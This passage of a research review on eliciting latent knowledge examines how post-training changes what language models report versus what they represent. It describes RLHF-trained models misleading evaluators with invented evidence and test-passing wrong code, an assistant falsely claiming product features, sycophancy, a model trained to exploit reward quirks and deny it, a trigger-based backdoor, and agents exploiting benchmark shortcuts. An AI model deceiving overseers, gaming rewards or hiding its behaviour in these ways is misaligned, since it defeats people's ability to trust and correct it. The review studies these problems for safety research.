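Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They restate the hypothesis as the claim that a pre-trained model greatly shortens the program needed to reach a given score on many tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that models keep improving with more examples is compatible with this claim, because the last few points of a score may require more bits of program than the first few.

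They also tried Chen and colleagues' method, which changes only the output layer, on Olmo 3 7B. The resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with those from the other methods they tried. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear layer can read.

Adapting networks with random weights by the same methods tests how much pre-training contributes. A randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B scored at best 1.1 percent on school mathematics, compared with 67.6 percent after pre-training. Full post-training raised scores further. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent in instruction following.

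The claim that pre-training supplies most of what an assistant needs has held up well, but a small set of well-written examples has not proved enough to use all of it. We can also no longer infer much about format from the revised hypothesis, because a short program could change the style, select a speaker or give access to stored facts, and we could not tell which from its length.

### What stays in place inside the network

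Researchers can also look inside the network to see what tuning has changed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* first compares where a base model and its tuned versions store facts. The researchers give a model a true statement, such as one that places Paris in France, and a matching false one that places Seattle there. They then rerun the false statement, but replace the internal state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the true run. If the model now tends to judge the false statement true, that state carried relevant information.

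Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the information is. On seven datasets, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's assistant correlated at between 0.98 and 0.998. These figures somewhat overstate the match, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Still, the large effects were in the same places, mostly at the tokens for the city and the country and at the last token.

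States moved from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but states moved the other way often failed. Tuning therefore seems to keep the old ways of representing facts and add new ones. This supports a mixture of the format and knowledge accounts, although a new representation can encode a fact the base model already represented.

Instruction tuning changed the network's direction for truth very little. The researchers computed this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe made from the base model's direction classified the assistant's activations about as well as one made from the assistant's own, differing by less than four percentage points on six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding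 the assistant's own.

Refusal was different. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent. In one case, adding the base model's direction made the instruction-tuned version refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing it did nothing to stop that model from refusing harmful ones. Post-training therefore seems to largely build or rebuild refusal. The researchers could not explain why tuned models differ from base models in confidence, because the neurons known to adjust it were largely the same before and after training.

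*Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes a similar pattern for emotions, in which probes detect emotional content equally well in base and tuned models, although tuning rearranges how the network represents it.

The stable truth direction is encouraging for ELK but ambiguous. The researchers found it with simple statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, where the truth matches what informed people believe, so a direction that tracks either one would pass all of these tests. The direction may also matter less in harder cases, since Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth worked worse on chat models than on base models when a user's opinion had changed the answer.

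### The assistant as a selected character

If tuning selects a speaker, the effect of an example should depend on what it implies about the speaker as well as on the response it contains. In a case Marks and colleagues describe, training on insecure code can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This difference is hard to explain on the format account, because the responses are the same in both cases. On the selection account, the prompt matters because someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes it on request may only be doing what they were asked.

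Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how a network's activations represent the character it is speaking as. They had three assistants answer 240 questions in the roles of 275 characters and averaged the activations for each role. The main direction of variation among these averages ran from ghosts and bards to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant close to the consultants.

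Lu and colleagues passed the Gemma 2 27B assistant's responses through the base model and found nearly the same directions as in the tuned model. They then added the direction that separates the assistant from other characters to the activations of two base models. When these models completed phrases such as "My job is to", they described helpful people such as therapists and consultants more often, and spiritual callings less often. They conclude that the assistant mainly gets its character from helpful people in the pre-training text, and that tuning adds associations such as being an AI.

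These results support the selection account, but the Gemma comparison shows only that the base model can tell the characters apart when reading them, not that it could portray them equally well. The directions that distinguish characters account for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations when the models answer ordinary users. Much of the rest probably reflects the response's topic, so a speaker's position on the axis may not reveal which facts it draws on.

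Other findings suggest that tuning does more than choose among ready-made characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how the tuned model Gemma 3 4B represents itself as the default assistant, as an assigned character such as a janitor or a dog, and as the writer of a story. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into simpler features, then tested each feature by strengthening or suppressing it. Some features brought out assistant-like behaviour, and in the middle and later layers these were active for the assistant and, to a lesser degree, for assigned characters, but not for characters in stories. An assigned role therefore seems to be a part the assistant plays. However, only 15 such features survived the filtering, and without the base model for comparison we can't tell whether tuning created them.

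In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants pick up traits from human characters they resemble, including quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Probably no coherent character in the pre-training text has this habit, so tuning can evidently add traits to a speaker as well as select one. If the base model gives such a speaker a small probability, specifying it would take many bits.

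*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to make the selection account true by design. A model following a written constitution writes short first-person reflections on documents, and the researchers insert these into the pre-training text after a special marker. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to a speaker that already exists. Developers might use the same approach to create a speaker who reports more than most writers do, but the reflections would still contain only what the model writing them could work out from each document.

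### When a stored fact cannot come out

The clearest evidence on access comes from models trained on biographies of invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 people, each containing six facts: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on these biographies from scratch, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning questions did not cover the people in the test, so the models had to take correct answers from the biographies.

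In the basic version, each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order. The models learned to reproduce the biographies, but after fine-tuning they could answer almost no questions about the people in the test half. Larger models, longer pre-training and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy improved greatly when the pre-training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, or put the sentences in a different order.

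Probes showed why. In a fixed biography, the model can predict where Anya worked from her name and the five sentences before the workplace. It never has to produce the fact from the name alone, which is all a question supplies, and it spreads the information over the words of the biography. If the order and wording vary, the workplace may come first, so the model has to learn to recall it from the name alone. It then stores the fact in a form that a nearly linear probe can read from the hidden state at the name, and fine-tuning can connect this to an answer.

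These models are a clear example of latent knowledge. They use a fact to predict text but fail to state it when asked, and training all the weights on correct answers about other people does not fix this. The selection account can't explain the failure, because no choice of speaker helps if the question doesn't lead the model to retrieve the fact. The experiment supports the access account but adds the condition that pre-training must store a fact in a form that tuning can make accessible.

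A model that can recite Anya's biography but can't directly say where she works could recite the biography first, then read the workplace from its own text. An assistant that reasons at length might learn to do this, so failing to answer immediately doesn't prove that it can never retrieve the fact. But the model needs suitable opening words to start reciting, and for most of what a large model has learned, nobody knows what those words would be.

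Putting questions into pre-training also helped. Models that learned from biographies and questions together correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the test half, or 77.7 percent when a Llama model had written more natural biographies. Current practice has moved in this direction. Olmo 3, for example, includes instruction data in its midtraining. In another experiment, varied biographies for some "celebrities" also made facts about other people easier to extract. This is hopeful for ELK, because the way a model stores well-documented facts seems to carry over to poorly documented ones.

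Every biography and every answer in the question data was correct, so the text, a reader's beliefs and the truth all agreed. An extracted answer therefore shows that the model can retrieve the answer from the text it stored, but not that it would give the true answer if the text were wrong.

### Facts that tuned models no longer give

Tuning may also make some facts harder to get out of a model. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, measured what models know without asking them questions in words. To test whether a model knew Einstein's year of birth, they gave it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and checked how it continued. They also calculated the probability of each of 100 possible answers by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and counted the fact as known if the correct answer was the most probable.

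In tests on four open models, this method extracted 61 percent of facts on average, compared with 45 percent for questions and phrases written by people. Wu and colleagues then applied it to 49 models and 20,000 facts from Wikidata, and found that it extracted fewer facts from instruction-tuned models than from their base versions.

This result could mean that tuning damages knowledge, but the access account explains it equally well. The test favours base models, because continuing a list of names and dates is closer to pre-training than to conversation. A tuned model could still have the fact but be worse at recognizing what kind of answer should continue the list. Comparing 100 fixed answers removes the problem of how to phrase a reply, but not this one. The finding that base-model representations of facts still work in tuned models also gives the access account some support.

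Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by briefly retraining a tuned model on lists about a few people and then testing it on others. If the lost facts returned, tuning had only made them harder to reach. If they stayed lost across many kinds of prompts and probes, erasure would be the better explanation. The difference matters for ELK because a better reporter might recover facts that the predictor still stores but no longer outputs, but no reporter can recover facts that tuning has erased.

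### Why a small change leaves the reporter undecided

If tuning changes only a few words of each answer and leaves the location of the network's facts and its truth direction unchanged, most of the reporter comes from pre-training. The important question is then which part of the base model the tuning draws on.

Results on TruthfulQA show that a shallow change can greatly affect a model's answers. Replacing only the output layer of the smaller Llama 2 model raised its share of true and informative answers from 34 to 66 percent. The base model often continued the text as a writer with a common misconception might, while the modified model answered more like a well-informed person. However, annotators could recognize or look up the right answers, so a simulator of a careful annotator would have improved in this way, as would a direct translator.

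Researchers could distinguish a translator from a simulator by changing the biography experiment. They could give some people the wrong birth city in every biography, while other documents in the training text, such as school registers and train tickets, point to the right one. Working out the right city and remembering what the biographers wrote would both help a model predict the documents. The researchers would then tune the model on questions about people whose biographies are correct, and ask it about the others. A translator would name the city that the registers and tickets imply, and a simulator would name the one in the biography. Both could learn from the same number of examples and answer in the same style, so their answers would differ only in the city named.

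## Whether tuned models report what they know or what evaluators accept

We can tell a direct translator from a human simulator by training a model on answers from a fallible source, then checking whether it repeats the source's mistakes on questions where it has better information. Real models may repeat some mistakes and correct others, so we need to measure how often a model repeats them and whether it had the information to avoid them. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of fallible source, including small models, sensors and people with little time.

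### A small model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model play the part of the human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger base model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on those labels. To estimate the best the large model could do, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. They define the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

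$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}},$$

where the student is the large model trained on flawed labels and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct ones. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as the copy scores 1.

A student can have a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) and still repeat most of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, the student answers 69 correctly, and the ceiling is 90. The student has recovered 9 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.3. If 57 of its correct answers are on questions the supervisor also got right, the other 12 must be on the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong, and the student repeats the supervisor's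 mistakes on the remaining 28.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% for small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
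| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the responses first, without the ratings |

The preference task comes closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. But its "correct" labels are human ratings, so even a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student predicts those ratings as well as a model trained on them directly. The language benchmarks and chess puzzles are more informative for ELK.

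The students did copy mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

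The confidence loss is a regularizer that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat y),$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, $p$ is the student's probability, $y$ is the supervisor's label and $\hat y$ is whichever answer the student currently favours. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student leans towards "no" and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the two terms together act like a single label of 0.35 for "yes". Training then pushes the student further towards "no", against its supervisor.

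Burns and colleagues found that this loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more closely than the labels it was trained on. However, the loss strengthens whatever answer the student was already likely to give, whether true or false. Label-free fine-tuning carries the same risk.

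The students' activations still contained some of the correct answers that the students failed to give. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the base model's final activations averaged 72 percent accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78 percent, noticeably better than the tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82 percent. Mallen and colleagues likewise recovered correct answers from models they had trained to make errors. Both results show a gap between what a tuned network represents and what it reports, but the probe in the weak-to-strong experiment needed correct labels on tasks where ELK assumes we have none.

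### Why people may be easier to imitate than small models

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Pre-training teaches models to predict people but not small language models, so a future model may imitate a human supervisor more easily than their student models imitated a small one. The students had also probably read text related to many of the tasks, such as simple science questions, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out.

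They partly addressed the second concern with an experiment in which AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a much better vision model that had learned from images without labels. The stronger model did considerably better than AlexNet, so weak supervision can bring out abilities that a model never saw demonstrated. The experiment doesn't address the concern about imitation, because the vision model hadn't learned to predict AlexNet either.

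Later theory makes that concern more serious. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of different quality. A base model can represent many human mistakes in detail, so a student with a human supervisor will probably filter out fewer errors than these experiments suggest.

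A student can also outperform its supervisor without having any latent knowledge. If the supervisor follows a simple rule but gets 20 percent of its labels wrong at random, a student that learns the rule and ignores the errors will be more accurate, even if it knew nothing about the subject beforehand. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for the gains, none of which requires the student to know the answers already: the student has more capacity, its training is more strongly regularized, or its training stops before it absorbs the supervisor's errors.

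ARC's human simulator makes systematic errors, which are harder to handle than random ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt learning when the new questions differ from the training ones. ELK involves such a change, from cases people can judge to cases they can't. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training for too long on weak labels, which fits the fall in accuracy that the OpenAI team saw.

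### A gap of 0.97 that did not transfer

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a newer paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows how far the method can go and how easily its results can mislead. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which chat response people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about \$18,000, and reached 0.97.

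One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, trained a contrast-consistent probe on the student's activations and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed. It then adjusted the student so that its choice between two responses didn't depend on which came first. Much of the information this method uses comes from the student, and the supervisor's labels serve as a rough guide.

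The agents never saw the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The correct labels therefore helped them choose among methods, which would be impossible for questions whose answers are unknown. Wen and colleagues also caught agents exploiting shortcuts. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could often find the correct answer without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge.

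The researchers tried two of the methods on other datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's own first guesses were much worse. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, since they tested only a forced choice between "A" and "B". A method that recovers nearly the whole gap on one pair of models may therefore recover almost nothing on another.

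### The vault, rebuilt in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, rebuilt ARC's original problem, in which the flawed answers come from sensors instead of the classifier used in the weak-to-strong experiments. Their vault is a list, in a short Python program, that at first contains a `Diamond` object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three sensors then measure the vault's greatest shine and greatest hardness and check whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

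In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and other code has changed the functions that report the shine and the description. All three sensors indicate a diamond that is gone. The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the sensors give the same readings and the diamond is still in the vault.

The training data have two parts. In the *trusted* part, the code is simple enough to rule out successful tampering, so the sensors are always right. In the *untrusted* part, tampering sometimes succeeds, but the training labels don't show when. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model to predict the sensor readings on both parts, producing something close to ARC's predictor. They wanted a reporter that scores real positives above fake ones.

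One way to elicit what a model knows is to fine-tune the whole network on trusted examples and hope that it learns "the diamond is there" rather than "the sensors are positive". Both fit those examples perfectly. Another way is to freeze the predictor and train a probe on it. One such probe looks for evidence of tampering. It learns from untrusted cases where the sensors disagree, on the assumption that failed attempts to fool all the sensors leave the same traces as successful ones.

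Roger and colleagues tested these methods on the vault and on three other datasets:

| Question for the reporter | How the methods compared |
|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the Python vault? | Four newer techniques beat ordinary fine-tuning |
| Did the AI in a story make its profit, or only fool the auditor? | Three kinds of probe beat fine-tuning, and the one that looks for tampering did best |
| Did a given condition trigger the edits to a text, or did others imitate their effect? | Two kinds of probe beat fine-tuning but stayed well below a probe trained on the truth |
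| Is a function correct, or does it only pass its tests? | Ordinary fine-tuning did best, though every method did poorly |

Keeping the predictor fixed helped in three of the four cases. This is encouraging for a reporter that developers can separate from the predictor, but freezing the network was not enough by itself. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples still tended to rank fake successes above real ones. It is also unclear how close the best techniques came to the ideal on the vault, because in one part of the paper they almost match a probe trained on the true answers, while in another none comes close.

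The probes failed on the programming task, which is the most realistic of the four. The model was also poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have represented whether the function was correct. The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering in advance. No model had been trained to evade the detector, whereas the search procedure in ARC's example would keep looking for tampering that the reporter misses.

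### When people approve more wrong answers

In preference training, real people take the place of the sensors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was rewarded by a model trained to imitate evaluators of such arguments, and another by a model trained on general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

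The researchers then asked people to judge the outputs, with three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program:

| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
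| Programs, reward from simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of them. The evaluators spent the full three minutes on passages from both models and slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't simply getting careless. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, correctness rose and the model misled people far less often. The imperfect reward was therefore probably responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

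After training, the model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, including tests the model had never seen. To write such programs, the model must have learned something about how people check them, which makes it resemble a human simulator. But it may not have known how to write the correct program.

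Wen and colleagues used a probe to test whether their models had an internal sign that their answers were wrong. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. On their own models, the probe did little better than chance. The models may have had no such sign, or the probe may have missed it. It was trained on replies to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which have little in common with subtle programming errors.

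The question of knowledge is easier to settle if researchers give the model the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used an imaginary shop in which an assistant can see details of the products that the customer cannot. Suppose a customer wants a phone that supports 5G. The assistant's information on the cheapest phone may confirm that it does, rule it out or leave it open. RLHF had trained the assistant for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after this training were:

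| What the assistant's information indicates | It claims the feature is there | It admits not knowing | It says the feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Missing | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The model's answers to a separate multiple-choice question changed much less than its claims to customers, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. That seems right, though a multiple-choice answer is also an output, not a direct reading of what the network represents.

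This is good evidence that preference training can make a model's reports differ from what it knows. It is weaker evidence for a human simulator, since the assistant could have produced most of this pattern just by learning to sound positive about products. Its answers still depended partly on the facts, since it claimed the feature 30 points more often when the feature was there than when it was missing.

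### Agreement that comes before tuning, and agreement that comes after

Researchers have disagreed about whether post-training causes sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes evidence that some forms of it increase after RLHF, perhaps because raters prefer responses that agree with them. But researchers had already found sycophancy in base models.

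Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting only changed answers. They measure the model's *gap*, which is the log-odds by which its own answer leads the answer that someone will suggest, and the *push*, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap before the suggestion} - \text{gap after it}.$$

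The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. Its tuned version has a gap of 4, and the same suggestion pushes it by 2.5, so it keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look more independent than the base model, even though the suggestion moved it further.

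A study of 13 models from five families, where each family had a base model and at least one post-trained descendant, found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. When a prompt already contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model gives it some weight, and more if it comes from a professor than from someone unreliable. Post-training keeps this ranking of sources but changes how much weight each one gets. When a user objects after the model has answered, base models largely stick to their answers, while every post-trained model abandons its answers more often than its base model does, regardless of how confident it was in them.

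We would expect a model that predicts human text to defer to sources in its prompt, since in that text a professor's answer is usually better than a stranger's, and this deference can help the model find the truth. Giving in to an objection looks more like a product of post-training. When the user names another answer, most of the post-trained models abandon firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This is hard to explain as a sensible response to doubt, since a model weighing evidence should give up its weakest answers first.

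A model could defer to users by following a simple rule, such as changing its answer whenever a user disagrees, without working out what the user would conclude from a faked camera picture. The base model's deference suggests that the ability to weigh what different people say exists before tuning, but not that the tuned model uses it to answer ordinary questions.

### Facts a model can recognize but not produce

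Models also fail to state facts when nobody is pushing them towards a wrong answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared how well models rank possible answers using their output probabilities and using their internal activations. For each question they measured knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

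*External* knowledge is measured by scores computed from the output probabilities alone, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. *Internal* knowledge is measured by a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and an answer. *Hidden* knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the best external one.

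One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer first in three pairs, ranking by its probability of "True" did so in five, and ranking by the probe's score did so in all eight.

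On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the internal score was on average 40 percent higher than the best external score across three instruction-tuned models. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, largely because Llama was better at judging whether answers were true. For about 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

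Hidden knowledge of this kind limits what better sampling and reinforcement learning can achieve. The models' usual answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. Taking the most common of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.0 percent, and letting the probe choose among them raised it to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the correct answer to any set that lacked it, the probe's choice was right 32.0 percent of the time.

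The probe learned from answers with known labels, and its success on new questions may depend on how plausible an answer sounds as well as on stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing many wrong answers of the same type that the model found plausible. But they tested no base models, so we can't tell whether post-training caused the gap, narrowed it or had no effect on it.

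### Telling the explanations apart

A model that gives a false answer despite having the correct information may be simulating a person, but it may also have poor access to the fact, have drawn an unlucky sample or have learned a habit of style from its raters. Sampling noise explains little of the gap on the trivia questions, since choosing the most common answer improved the score by less than a point. Poor access explains it much better. Few raters have an opinion about who made the Volvo B58, so the model has no obvious human belief to imitate. In the imaginary shop, however, the prompt contained the relevant fact, so a sales habit learned from satisfied customers is the more natural explanation.

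The explanations predict different results if we vary the questions and the conditions:

| Explanation | Which wrong answers we should see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulation | The evaluators' own mistakes, question by question | Describing an evaluator who has better information |
| Poor access | Mistakes that need not match what evaluators believe | A different prompt, or time to recall related facts |
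| Sampling noise | Different mistakes on different attempts | Taking the most common answer |
| Style learned from raters | The same slant on many questions, such as optimism or agreement | Asking for a bare answer in a neutral format |

Researchers could take questions on which a probe ranks the true answer first, and compare those where evaluators share a particular false belief with equally difficult ones where they have no belief. Suppose a tuned model states the truth on 30 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, and most of its errors in the first group repeat the evaluators' false beliefs. Poor access and sampling noise should affect both groups about equally, so they would not explain the 40-point difference. If the base model showed a 35-point difference on the same questions, most of the imitation would come from pre-training, whereas a 5-point difference would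 mean that most came from tuning.

A similar comparison would test whether people are easier to imitate than small models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on labels from people with a known misconception and another on labels from a small model with the same overall accuracy. A lower PGR with the human labels would support Burns and colleagues' worry. They suggest a close variant in which third-grade pupils supervise a strong model.

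The most direct test for simulation is to change the described evaluator, and Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Each prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a number $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned $s$. Accepting a wrong sum therefore earned more than rejecting it when $s = 1.4$, and less when $s = 0.6$.

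The model then received a description of an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, which it had never seen in training. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. When the descriptions in training didn't match the rewards, the figure was 47.6 percent. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect, so the average combines two very different outcomes.

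In the successful runs, the model evidently could do the sums and used the evaluator's description to decide whether to report the results. Poor access to the results can't explain why it sometimes withheld them. But it had been trained to use the description, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary assistant also adjusts its answers to an imagined evaluator. The experiment was also limited to one-digit sums, which people can easily check.

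The passage questions that Wen and colleagues used would make a better test. Readers with no time limit established the right answers, but readers given three minutes often got them wrong. Researchers could give the same passages twice to an assistant trained only in the ordinary way, once with a description of a hurried reader and once with a description of an unhurried panel. If its answers changed mainly on the questions that hurried readers get wrong, that would show it was using a model of the reader to answer.

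## Training a reporter that can be separated again

An ordinary assistant uses the same weights for reporting as for everything else, which leaves little for ARC's penalties to apply to. Some newer methods separate the reporter again. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the reporter in an adapter that developers switch on only after the model has answered. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a second copy of a model to answer questions about the first copy's activations. OpenAI's "confessions" method (December 2025) keeps one set of weights but rewards the report separately. Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training also uses one model, but changes the description of the judge.

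| Method | What stays fixed | What training changes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adapter | The model that answers | An adapter that is on only during the report | A stronger model that has seen two versions of each response |
| Activation oracle | The model that supplies the activations | An adapter on a second copy of that model | System prompts, existing datasets and ordinary text |
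| Confessions | Nothing | The weights that also write the answers | A reward for honesty alone |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | The original weights, under an adapter that is always on | The adapter | Flawed feedback, with a description of its flaws |

### An honest character in an adapter

In split personality training, the model first answers the user with the adapter off. Developers then switch the adapter on and add a short instruction, such as a request to review the answer for flattery. The model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Developers remove the review before the conversation continues, so it cannot influence the assistant's later answers. They can therefore make the reviewer very suspicious without making the assistant less useful.

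The labels come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one meant to cause a particular fault. If the task was to comment on a user's essay, for example, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. Claude then compared the model's responses to the two prompts and wrote a review in the first person. After filtering, Dietz and colleagues had 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models.

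The two prompts are meant to keep the adapter from becoming a human simulator. Dietz and colleagues argue that if someone who saw only the response could have written the review, the easiest thing for the adapter to learn would be to imitate that person. Claude had information that such a reader would lack, namely which prompt had produced each response. But the adapter sees the system prompt too, and can learn to report a fault in the response whenever the prompt looks suspicious. The researchers tried to filter out examples where the prompt or the response revealed the fault.

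They tested the method on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model, such as a preference for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. None of the adapter's training examples contained these quirks. Half of the test responses did:

| Reviewer | Quirky responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The quirky model, without an adapter | 0% | 100% |
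| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter on while the model rereads the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter on only from the start of the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The model often named the quirk in its reviews. In one, it wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". In an empty conversation, with no response to review, it listed habits it had in other languages, including asking German speakers for tips.

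This is good evidence that an adapter can bring out facts that a model has learned to deny, but weaker evidence that the adapter reports why the model wrote a particular response. Once the reviewer has access to the network's knowledge of the quirks, it could simply check the response against them, as any informed reader could.

The comparison with ordinary Llama is also not quite fair, since that model was not trained as a reviewer. A better control would train the same kind of adapter on ordinary Llama and give it the same responses. This would be a practical version of ARC's specificity test, which seemed to fail for language models because changing the predictor would break a human simulator as well as a translator. Here, however, the two models have nearly the same knowledge of people and differ mainly in their knowledge of the quirks. A reviewer that simulates an outside reader should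 therefore do about equally well on both, while one that uses the hidden knowledge should do much better on the quirky model.

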